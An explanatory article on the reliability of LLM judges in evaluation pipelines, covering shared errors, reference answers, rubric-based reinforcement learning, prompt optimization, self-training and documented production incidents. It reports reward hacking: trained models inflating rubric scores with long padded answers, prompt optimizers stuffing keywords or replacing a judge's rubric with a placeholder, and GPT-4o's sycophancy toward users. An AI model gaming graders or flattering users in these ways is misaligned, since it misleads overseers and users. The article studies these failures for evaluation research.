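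But a team needs trusted labels to tell which judge is best. If it has them, it may do better to use that judge alone, as on SNLI, where the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. Otherwise, a panel is a reasonable way to avoid picking a bad judge. The shared errors remain either way, including the shop's 900 wrong refund dates.

Running one judge several times is cheaper than building a panel, but the votes are even less independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang and colleagues formed juries by sampling the same judge repeatedly on answer pairs built to mislead graders. Alibaba's small Qwen3-1.7B was 46.3% accurate with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because this judge was right less than half the time, five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. The actual votes were so similar that adding more hardly changed the accuracy.

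Across all their single-model juries on these pairs, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for predictions that used the measured correlation. Juries of different models also did worse than they would if their judges were independent.

### Does a different kind of judge make different mistakes?

All the judges so far are LLMs that write text, and they may share errors because they work in the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two classifiers, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Each reads an answer and a list of criteria and returns a probability for each permitted grade, with no written reasoning. The paper compared them with three inexpensive LLMs from 2026 (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on the same material from seven public benchmarks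 with human labels.

The classifiers were often about as accurate as the LLMs, which cost 16 to 357 times as much, but made many of the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales and checked how the three LLMs had graded those 84 items. Of the 252 LLM verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong grade.

Some overlap would occur even without shared errors, for instance if every judge were strict. The baseline was therefore how often each LLM gave the same wrong grade on other items with the same criterion and human label, which predicted an overlap of 50.3%. The LLMs repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, against an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

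The human labels could be wrong instead. If the raters graded an item wrongly, a classifier and three LLMs that all grade it correctly will appear to share an error. This is a serious possibility because, in the six datasets with several raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. The raters were unanimous on the other ten, so rater disagreement cannot explain those.

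Noisy human labels could also explain why the judges agreed more with one another than with people on all seven datasets, because noise lowers the judges' agreement with the labels but doesn't affect their agreement with one another. On HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies, agreement averaged 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and human labels, on a scale like kappa.

A shared tendency to grade harshly would have a similar effect. Human raters put 36.3% of grades for essays by English learners in the top two levels, but neither Jev nor any of the three LLMs put more than 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that were missing from the criteria the judges read. If so, adding judges with the same criteria would not supply the missing information.

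Combining the classifiers and LLMs also helped little. In a cascade, a cheap judge grades everything and passes its low-confidence cases to a more expensive one. The cascade can beat the expensive judge only on cases that the cheap judge gets right and the expensive one gets wrong. With Jev as the first stage and the inexpensive LLMs as the second, the best cascade beat the best single judge by 2.7 points, even though the researchers chose the cutoff on the test data. Juries that mixed classifiers and LLMs never did significantly better than their most accurate member.

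Still, judges need not fail together. On the learner essays, the Decider matched the human grade about half the time, nearly as often as one rater matched the others, while the best of the inexpensive LLMs matched it 29.8% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain this result, so it does not show how to build a judge with different weaknesses.

Judges may also share a target system's idea of what a good assistant is like. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 25 models describe their own behavior in a questionnaire and then collected 2,500 of their ordinary answers. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated these answers, but no judge rated models from its own company. The study also had 151 people rate a sample of 300 answers.

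One of the five traits was responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to a request and engages with it. The models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings of this trait, but only at 0.18 with the human ratings. The correlation with the judges' ratings remained after controlling for answer length and formatting. In a closed pipeline that used this panel to check them, the self-descriptions would therefore appear fairly accurate, although people who read the answers would mostly disagree.

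Contreras calls this pattern suggestive rather than established. It appeared on only one trait, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.042) before any correction for testing several traits. Noise in the human ratings also weakens their correlation with other measures, but correcting for it raises the correlation only from 0.18 to 0.26.

### Can models correct the judges?

Another approach is to have judges check one another. Yang and colleagues let pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds, without any trusted labels. When they paired a weak judge with a strong one, accuracy rose sharply between the first round and the final verdict. Qwen3-4B and the stronger GLM-5.1 gained 24.3 points and reached 89.7%, but this was no better than GLM-5.1 alone, which scored 90.0% on the same set. Pairs of strong judges gained at most 5 points.

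Even these gains are uncertain, because the experiment silently counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for answer A. Some of the apparent improvement may come from later rounds having more readable replies.

Software can also combine several model calls into one judgment. *Verdict* (2025), which describes a library for building such judges, reports that a simple one beat OpenAI's reasoning model o1 by 9.28% on the ExpertQA evaluation task, at a fraction of the cost. Extra computation can improve a judge, but it cannot supply a fact that every model in the chain lacks. The improvement could be measured only because the task comes with labels.

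#### Searching for unknown biases

Most tests of judges look for biases that researchers already know about, such as a preference for long answers. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automate the search for new ones. Their method starts with pairs of answers whose better member is known, and a list of seven familiar biases:

1. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer to appeal to one of the biases, while trying to keep it wrong.
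2. The judge chooses between the two answers and explains its choice.
3. The teacher reads the explanations for the wrong choices and proposes new biases that could account for them.
4. The teacher rewrites the worse answers in a second dataset to appeal to each proposed bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list and the process repeats.

The method found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges. Examples include overvaluing new or unusual information and preferring answers that match the source text exactly, even when a different answer is just as good. Appealing to these biases raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 points on average. Some of the biases may be noise, since any increase in the error rate is enough for a bias to count.

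Although the method is mostly automated, it relies on trusted labels at several points. RewardBench and JudgeBench both label the better answer in each pair. Lai and colleagues also used the method to build a harder version of JudgeBench, and four human annotators checked its pairs. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer on 74.7% of that version. This rate is not typical of normal use, because the set contains only pairs that another model had already judged incorrectly.

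The method could reveal that confident or unusual wording misleads the shop's judge. To detect the refund error, the method would need a pair in which someone had marked 14 days as right and 30 days as wrong.

#### Training judges to agree

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects its judges without trusted labels. Ten models answered the same prompts and then judged one another's answers in pairs. Each judge's choices produced a set of Elo ratings, which are scores calculated from wins and losses, as in chess. A small neural network then learned to adjust how much each comparison counted, so that every judge's ratings moved closer to the average of all ten judges.

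The team used human ratings only to test the result. In the table, spread is the standard deviation of the ratings that different judges gave the same model.

| Method | Spread between judges | Average correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 194 | 0.651 |
| UDA | 71 | 0.812 |
| UDA without information about the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.510 |

UDA made individual judges more consistent and more accurate. But the plain average of the ten judges correlated with human ratings at 0.89, so a team that could run all ten would have done better to average them.

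The last row shows the risk of using agreement as a goal. In this version, the network had no information about how closely each answer resembled what the judge itself would have written. The judges agreed with one another more than under the full method, but their ratings were further from human ratings than with no correction at all. A team with no human ratings would have only the first column and would choose the worst of the three methods.

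Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reinforce a bias that most of the judges share. At the shop, if nine judges used the old 30-day deadline and one used the current 14-day deadline, training would pull the one correct judge toward the wrong deadline.

### Giving the judge outside information

Judges do better on shared errors when they have information that neither they nor the target system would otherwise have used. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 LLM answers with human labels for correctness, including answers to a new set of finance questions. A judge's ability to grade an answer depended strongly on whether it could answer the question itself. A judge could have high overall agreement with the human labels and still struggle on the questions it could not answer, which are also the ones where it is most likely to share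 the target system's mistake.

*No Free Labels* recommends giving the judge a correct answer written by a person. An earlier paper, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), found that models that had answered a question wrongly could still grade other answers to it accurately once they had a reference answer.

Results from *AMA-Bench*, whose judge also receives reference answers, suggest the same. The judge, Qwen3-32B, agreed with GPT-5.4's verdicts on 92.8% of items, about as often as it agreed with human labels. In the study of classifiers, judges without references agreed with one another much more than with people. *AMA-Bench* shows no such gap, although the two studies used very different tasks.

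When no single answer is right, experts can write detailed criteria for grading answers. *PRBench* (2025) uses such criteria to test professional reasoning. On 101 tasks, two experts and several LLM judges decided whether each answer met each criterion. Agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.589 between the two experts. Experts had already decided what a good answer must contain, so the judges only had to check whether it was there.

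#### Will the judge follow the reference?

A reference helps only if the judge accepts it over its own beliefs. *Judging Against the Reference* replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade by them, so a judge should pass answers that match the wrong reference and fail the rest. Judges differed widely in how often they did this. The table shows the rates for four of them on science questions, where guessing would give 50%.

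| Judge | Original reference | Reference swapped for an unrelated answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points in any of the paper's main tests, although the paper concludes that more capable judges do not escape the problem. That conclusion held for larger models without reasoning. When the new reference was plausible, as 14 days would be, GPT-4o scored 77.1% on the science questions and GPT-5 scored 98.1%. Judges most often failed by rejecting an answer that matched the swapped reference. An older judge at the shop might therefore reject correct 14-day answers even when given the new deadline, while a recent reasoning model would probably follow the policy. The shop can test this by changing a few references and checking whether the verdicts change.

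#### Documents and tools

Someone has to write a reference answer for each question, which is practical for a fixed test but not for 10,000 new customer questions a week. One source document covers many questions. If the shop's judge reads the current refund policy and follows it, it will fail the 900 answers that say 30 days and pass the 100 that say 14. The dashboard will then show the true figure, 77%. With a panel of any size that relied on the old policy, the dashboard would still show 85%.

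Tools can provide information that no document contains. A judge that can search a booking database will notice a missing flight reservation, and one that can run code will see whether the code works. The evidence comes from the database or the program, and the judge only has to interpret it correctly.

Outside information can also be wrong. When models write the reference answers, as in the tests that Yuan and colleagues studied, their shared mistakes end up in the answer key. A document can cause the same problem if the assistant and the judge both rely on it. For example, if both look up the refund deadline on the shop's help page, which hasn't been updated since the policy changed, they will again agree on 30 days, and the judge will cite the page as evidence.

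## What goes wrong when a pipeline loses its ground truth?

If the shop's assistant, its judge and its help page all give the refund period as 30 days, the evaluation has no ground truth on refunds. The immediate harm is only a wrong figure on a dashboard, but the shop also uses that figure to decide which version to release, and it may later use the verdicts to tune prompts or train a model.

### Improvements look like regressions

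Correcting the assistant's refund deadline raised true quality from 77% to 86% but lowered the pass rate from 85% to 76%, because the judge still graded by the old policy. The shop's release gate requires a new version to score at least as high as the current one, so it blocks the better version.

The corrected assistant could still pass the gate if the developers also fixed 900 of its 1,400 other mistakes, which would raise its true quality to 95%. A worse assistant would pass without any of those fixes. The current version gives the right deadline in 100 of its 1,000 answers about refunds. If it always said 30 days instead, its true quality would be 76% and its pass rate 86%, so the shop would release it.

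A developer who read a few of the new failures would soon see what had happened, because the judge's stated reason would be the old policy. But by checking those failures, the developer would be supplying trusted labels, which a fully automatic gate doesn't have.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes cases from months of running automatic gates in production. In Wahi's system, one language model rewrites the prompts of another, which mostly reviews contracts for legal and commercial problems. The system keeps a new prompt only if the pass rate does not fall. One new prompt made the reviewing model return correct findings as a list, but the scoring script could not read lists and crashed. Where the run continued after the crash, it recorded a pass rate of 0% and the system discarded the prompt.

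In another case, the judge itself was wrong. A contract clause contained an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal and a stray semicolon. The agent flagged the term as the main violation, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging the semicolon.

These cases show that a pipeline can penalize correct work, although neither came from a mistake that the agent and the judge shared. The shop's reversal is a prediction from arithmetic, and its closest experimental support is the ranking reversal that Dorner and colleagues produced on MMLU, partly with hypothetical models.

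### Real faults pass unseen

Developers usually look for faults among the outputs that failed. At the shop, the 1,500 answers that failed include none of the 900 wrong refund dates. If the team gradually fixes the mistakes it can see and leaves the refund answers as they are, the numbers change as follows.

| | Now | Half of the visible mistakes fixed | All visible mistakes fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
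| Wrong answers that fail | 1,400 | 700 | 0 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Pass rate | 85% | 92% | 99% |
| True quality | 77% | 84% | 91% |
| Specificity of the judge | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0 |

The judge is the same in all three columns. Its specificity falls because the team removes the mistakes the judge can detect, until only the ones it accepts are left. If the shop measured specificity only at the start, its estimate would be too high for later versions, and a bound on quality based on that estimate would be too optimistic.

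A judge can pass work that has serious faults. Wahi compared a judge's ratings of software with those of human experts on a five-point scale. One service requested memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which eventually crashes the program. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and the expert gave it 1. Another package contained working passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4. Telling the judge to pay more attention would not have helped, because it had identified the code that discarded the errors and classed it as defensive.

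### When the system learns from the verdicts

A team can also use verdicts to improve the product directly. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes several drafts and sends the one the judge rates highest. Suppose the drafts vary independently and match the shop's current figures, so each refund draft has a 90% chance of saying 30 days and each draft on another topic has an 84% chance of being right.

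| Drafts per question | Refund answers with the right deadline (of 1,000) | Pass rate | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 85% | 77% |
| 2 | 10 | 97.7% | 87.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 99.7% | 89.7% |
| Many | 0 | 100% | 90% |

The method raises overall quality because the judge catches mistakes that don't involve refunds. But it makes answers about refunds worse by removing the few correct ones the assistant used to give. Actual quality stops at 90%, while the score on the dashboard approaches 100%.

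Quality levels off in this example, but it can also fall, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They worked with reward models, which score answers much as a judge does. They used one fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models to imitate it. They then optimized a language model against one of the imitations, the proxy, and tracked the gold score as they did so.

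*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the result in terms of K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's answers have moved from those of the original. The gold score first rises in proportion to √K and then declines. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √K.

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The coefficients α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the fit could predict the peak for other sizes. The "human" in this experiment was a model, so the gold score could be measured as often as necessary.

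An imperfect judge does not always cause a decline. A constant bias leaves rankings intact, so choosing the judge's favorite does no harm, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. Harm comes from errors that depend on what the answer is like. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

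score = true quality + bias + noise,

and defines *reward hacking* as the case where optimization raises the bias term while true quality stalls or falls.

#### Training against a rubric

Much recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. When no program can check the answers, an LLM judge with a rubric often scores them.

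In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using a weak judge in one run and a strong judge in another. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics but had no influence on training. At regular intervals, the team calculated what share of the model's newly earned rubric points all three panel members rejected.

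| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Newly earned points the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Newly earned points the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score | Peaked at 0.293, then lost a quarter of the gain | Still improving at the end (0.316) |

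HealthBench is a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians. Under the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off, so a team that saw only the training score would have had no reason to stop. The weak judge typically erred by giving full credit for half of a two-part criterion or by accepting an answer that was merely on topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

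A strong judge did not make up for a poor rubric. The panel preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of questions when it graded with the rubric, but its members preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged the answers as a whole without it. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little penalized false or irrelevant material.

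Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. Tracking it could keep a team from training too long, but would not expose a factual error such as the 30-day deadline, because the model would make that error with or without the rubric.

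*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a much larger decline in training on medical questions. Its two measures come from HealthBench. Coverage, the kind of score the training rewarded, counts how many of a question's detailed criteria an answer meets. Appropriateness uses criteria that practicing physicians wrote and the training never used, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. For Qwen3-4B, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

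The trained model wrote answers four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. This was largely because of how the reward added up points. Naming another concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, so a model could make up for a missed emergency with a long list of minor items. When the researchers kept every criterion but gave credit only when an answer met a whole group of them, appropriateness recovered about a third of its loss, whereas cutting the answers by 42% made almost no difference.

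How much of this damage a team would see depends on the grader. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but a judge from the same family as the training judge found a smaller loss. When the two outside judges compared science answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons and GPT-5.6 Luna in 90.3%. Both preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue, so training on a rubric does not always make answers worse.

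*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and the study by Mahmoud and colleagues both used models to apply the final criteria, even where people had written those criteria. They provide strong evidence that a training judge's score can diverge from the verdicts of better or differently instructed judges, but weaker evidence about what people would have thought of the answers.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares a training judge with a stronger one every 20 steps and explains why the comparison is still useful. A fixed bias in either judge shifts its whole score curve up or down, but can't make one curve rise while the other falls. A mistake shared by both judges would not show up as a gap between the curves.

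#### What human graders found

In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 translation systems, with automatic scores for 30 language pairs and grades from human professionals for about half of those pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on the automatic scores for all but one pair. In the human evaluation it did considerably worse than the top systems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best overall.

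In August, before the human results were in, the organizers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that automatic scores may favor systems that generate several translations and use a quality metric to choose among them. This is best-of-n sampling against a metric related to the one used for grading. The rankings alone do not establish that it explains Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead, but they show that a system can clearly win on automatic scores and still lose in human evaluation.

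#### Tuning prompts

The same effect can occur without training a model. In one of Wahi's loops, the judge checked whether an agent's explanation matched a human reviewer's. Because the judge gave great weight to certain keywords, the optimizer rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a block of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects in contracts.

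Another loop made the agent worse. A program that converted human reviews into labels marked a contract as compliant whenever a certain phrase was missing from the record. One contract lacked mandatory tax clauses. Its reviewer had written that it was in violation, but the program labeled it compliant. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, and the judge, following the label, counted this as a false alarm. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. With that label in place, restoring the rules would lower the score on this case again.

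In a third loop, an optimizer edited a judge's prompt to bring the judge's ratings closer to human ratings. It replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving ratings. The parser recorded each missing rating as a 3. Most human ratings were near the middle of the scale, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system therefore promoted the placeholder prompt, which a human audit caught.

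Wahi's test sets were small, with 9 to 100 cases, and most figures come from single runs. The optimization also appears to have produced real gains. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the cases the optimizer could see and by 10.5 on 19 held-out cases. Held-out cases help show whether a prompt has merely memorized its examples, but they are less useful for showing whether it merely fits the judge's preferences, because the same judge grades both groups.

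Feedback from a judge that lacks the necessary facts can do damage too. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a system revise its answers repeatedly in response to a judge's comments. When the judge lacked the material the answers had to respect, the revised answers were worse than the originals at both question answering and instruction following, and instruction following got worse with each further round. Giving the judge the user's request did not help as long as the constraints remained hidden. The shop's judge is in a similar position, since it would advise the assistant to change 14 days back to 30.

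In other cases, gains survive a change of judge. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) used Llama 3.3 both to choose prompts and to score the results, then had judges from other model families rescore the same outputs. Its prompts beat a rival method's by 4.68 to 4.50 with the original judge and stayed ahead with every other judge. All the judges had reference answers, which makes a shared mistake less likely.

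*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that the results of prompt tuning depend on which judge is used. Prompts tuned on a strict judge became narrow and did less well with a lenient judge. Prompts tuned on the lenient judge carried over better, and the strict judge sometimes scored them higher than the prompts tuned on the strict judge itself.

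### Training on one's own answers

Some training methods have no separate judge. The model answers each question several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards every attempt that matches it. If the shop's assistant says 30 days in nine attempts out of ten, the method rewards those nine and discourages the tenth, so the majority for 30 days grows in the next round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and reports that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

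Training a model on its own consensus answers can make it less accurate. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) tried this with a small model that identifies product attributes. The model gave seven answers per item, trained on those that matched the consensus, then produced new labels and trained again. Accuracy fell, and the paper suggests this happened because the labels came to reflect the model's biases, but it did not test this explanation separately.

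*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that this kind of training can collapse because it rewards consistency, even when the consistent answer is wrong. Training was much more stable, and performance about the same, when the labels came from a fixed earlier version of the model. Those labels don't drift as the model changes, but if the fixed version had learned the 30-day deadline, it would still label every refund question wrongly.

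The strongest evidence for self-training comes from *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). When the model's majority answer was wrong on a problem it had not trained on, training corrected the majority about three times as often as repeated sampling would by chance. This happened because training combines many questions into one update. A question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so one wrong label did little harm. The effects of wrong labels cancel out in a large enough batch if they push the model in unrelated directions, but some of the error remains at any batch size if they push in the same direction.

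*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* therefore predicts that self-training will fail where questions share the same error, as with widespread misconceptions. The shop's refund questions would fit, because they all have the same wrong label. This failure is still only a prediction, but the fall in accuracy on product properties was measured.

### Documented incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of faults that reached users despite extensive evaluation. These incidents show how long a fault can last when evaluations miss it, though neither company attributes any of them to an error shared by a judge and the model it graded.

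The best-known example is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model, though some expert testers had said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and launched the update.

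Human feedback was part of the cause here. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so their ratings were a poor substitute for ground truth about sycophancy.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August,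 but engineers had trouble distinguishing these reports from the usual level of complaints, and privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read.

Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- The company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Its own tests had shown only slightly lower intelligence, but users noticed and objected.
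- A bug repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which made it forgetful. The bug got past human and automated code review as well as several kinds of software test.
- An instruction to keep replies short reduced the quality of the code. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. A broader set of evaluations, which Anthropic ran only after the complaints, showed a drop of 3%.

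OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the incident closest to an entrenched error. It reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same task. The personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin", and the habit also spread to responses that didn't use the personality.

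OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewarded a model for mentioning goblins, the model then mentioned them more often, and some of its output became training data for later models. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone knew the cause. It traces the habit to a reward signal but does not say that the signal came from an LLM judge.

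The table gives the time from the start of each fault to the first main fix.

| Fault | Start | Fix | Time | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | April 24, 2025 | April 28 (rollback begins) | 4 days | User feedback and early usage |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 days | User reports |
| Corrupted characters in Claude's output | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 days | Investigation after user reports |
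| Less reasoning in Claude Code | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 days | User feedback |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 days | Investigation after user reports |
| Short replies in Claude Code | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 days | Broader evaluations after user reports |
| Goblins | November 2025 or earlier | March 2026 (personality retired) | About 4 months | Users and staff |

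In every case, people outside the automated evaluations provided the first clear sign, because the faults were visible in ordinary use. Someone who knows nothing about how the product works will find flattery, stray Thai characters and goblins odd, but will see nothing odd in an answer that gives the wrong refund deadline.

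## How many trusted labels are needed, and how should they be used?

If an expert who knew the current policies checked all 10,000 of the shop's weekly answers, the shop wouldn't need a judge. Checking a random sample takes far less work. Suppose the expert labels 400 of the week's answers, and the sample happens to match the week's proportions exactly.

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong | Total |
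|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 304 | 36 | 340 |
| Judge fails it | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 308 | 92 | 400 |

The simplest estimate, which ignores the judge, is 308 / 400 = 77%. Its standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 400) = 0.021, so the 95% margin is about four points either way. This is enough to show that the dashboard's 85% is wrong. The judge also graded the other 9,600 answers, and those verdicts can make the estimate more precise.

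### Two ways to correct the pass rate

Rogan and Gladen published the older correction in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. They take the formula that predicts the pass rate from the true rate and solve it for the true rate:

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the sample, sensitivity is 304 / 308 = 0.987 and specificity is 56 / 92 = 0.609. The estimate is therefore (0.85 + 0.609 − 1) / (0.987 + 0.609 − 1) = 0.77.

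The denominator is the judge's net detection rate, and dividing by it magnifies any sampling error in the numerator. With N unlabeled answers, m₀ bad and m₁ good answers in the sample, pass rate p, true rate θ and net detection rate J, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J².

For the shop, this gives a standard error of 0.022, slightly larger than if we ignored the judge. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which is estimated from only 92 bad answers.

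*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the two error rates. It adds the average gap between label and verdict in the random sample to the pass rate:

true rate = pass rate + average of (label − verdict).

The gap is +1 for each of the 4 right answers the judge failed, −1 for each of the 36 wrong answers it passed, and 0 for the rest. The estimate is 0.85 + (4 − 36)/400 = 0.85 − 0.08 = 0.77. This works whatever causes the judge's mistakes, because the average gap in a random sample differs from the average gap in the whole week only by chance.

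The variance has one part for the verdicts and one for the gaps:

variance of verdicts / N + variance of gaps / n = 0.1275 / 9,600 + 0.0936 / 400.

The standard error is 0.016. The method is more precise than the labels alone because the gap, which is zero for 90% of answers, varies less than the labels do.

A tuned version gives the judge's contribution a weight, λ:

true rate = average label + λ × (pass rate on unlabeled answers − pass rate in the sample).

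Setting λ = 1 gives the plain method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge. The best λ for the shop is about 0.79.

| Method | Standard error | Labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.022 | 360 |
| Labels alone | 0.021 | 400 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.016 | 720 |
| Tuned version | 0.015 | 760 |

The shop's judge therefore makes 400 labels as useful as about 1.8 times as many with the plain method and about 1.9 times as many with the tuned one.

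Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large random samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that no standard method beats the tuned version of prediction-powered inference when verdicts are pass/fail.

They tested the methods on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two chatbot replies. They estimated how often users preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using 10% of the users' votes as labels (41 to 49 per rival) and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. The tuned version gave 90% intervals that were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is most of the range from 0 to 1. Intervals based on uncorrected verdicts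 never contained the true rate for three of the six combinations of judge and rival.

However, these judges were weak and often disagreed with the users. Forty-five labels without a judge give an interval about 0.25 wide, so correcting the judges' verdicts removed the bias but didn't reduce the number of labels needed.

### A ceiling on the savings

A team can collect verdicts almost without limit, but Dorner and colleagues prove that this multiplies the value of its labels by at most

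1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between label and verdict. The limit applies to every unbiased method that uses only labels and pass/fail verdicts. For the shop, ρ² is 0.49, so even with unlimited verdicts, 400 labels could never be worth more than about 790.

Their main result is that a judge no better than the system it grades can at most double the value of the labels. This is because ρ² cannot exceed one half when the agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the share of outputs the system gets right.

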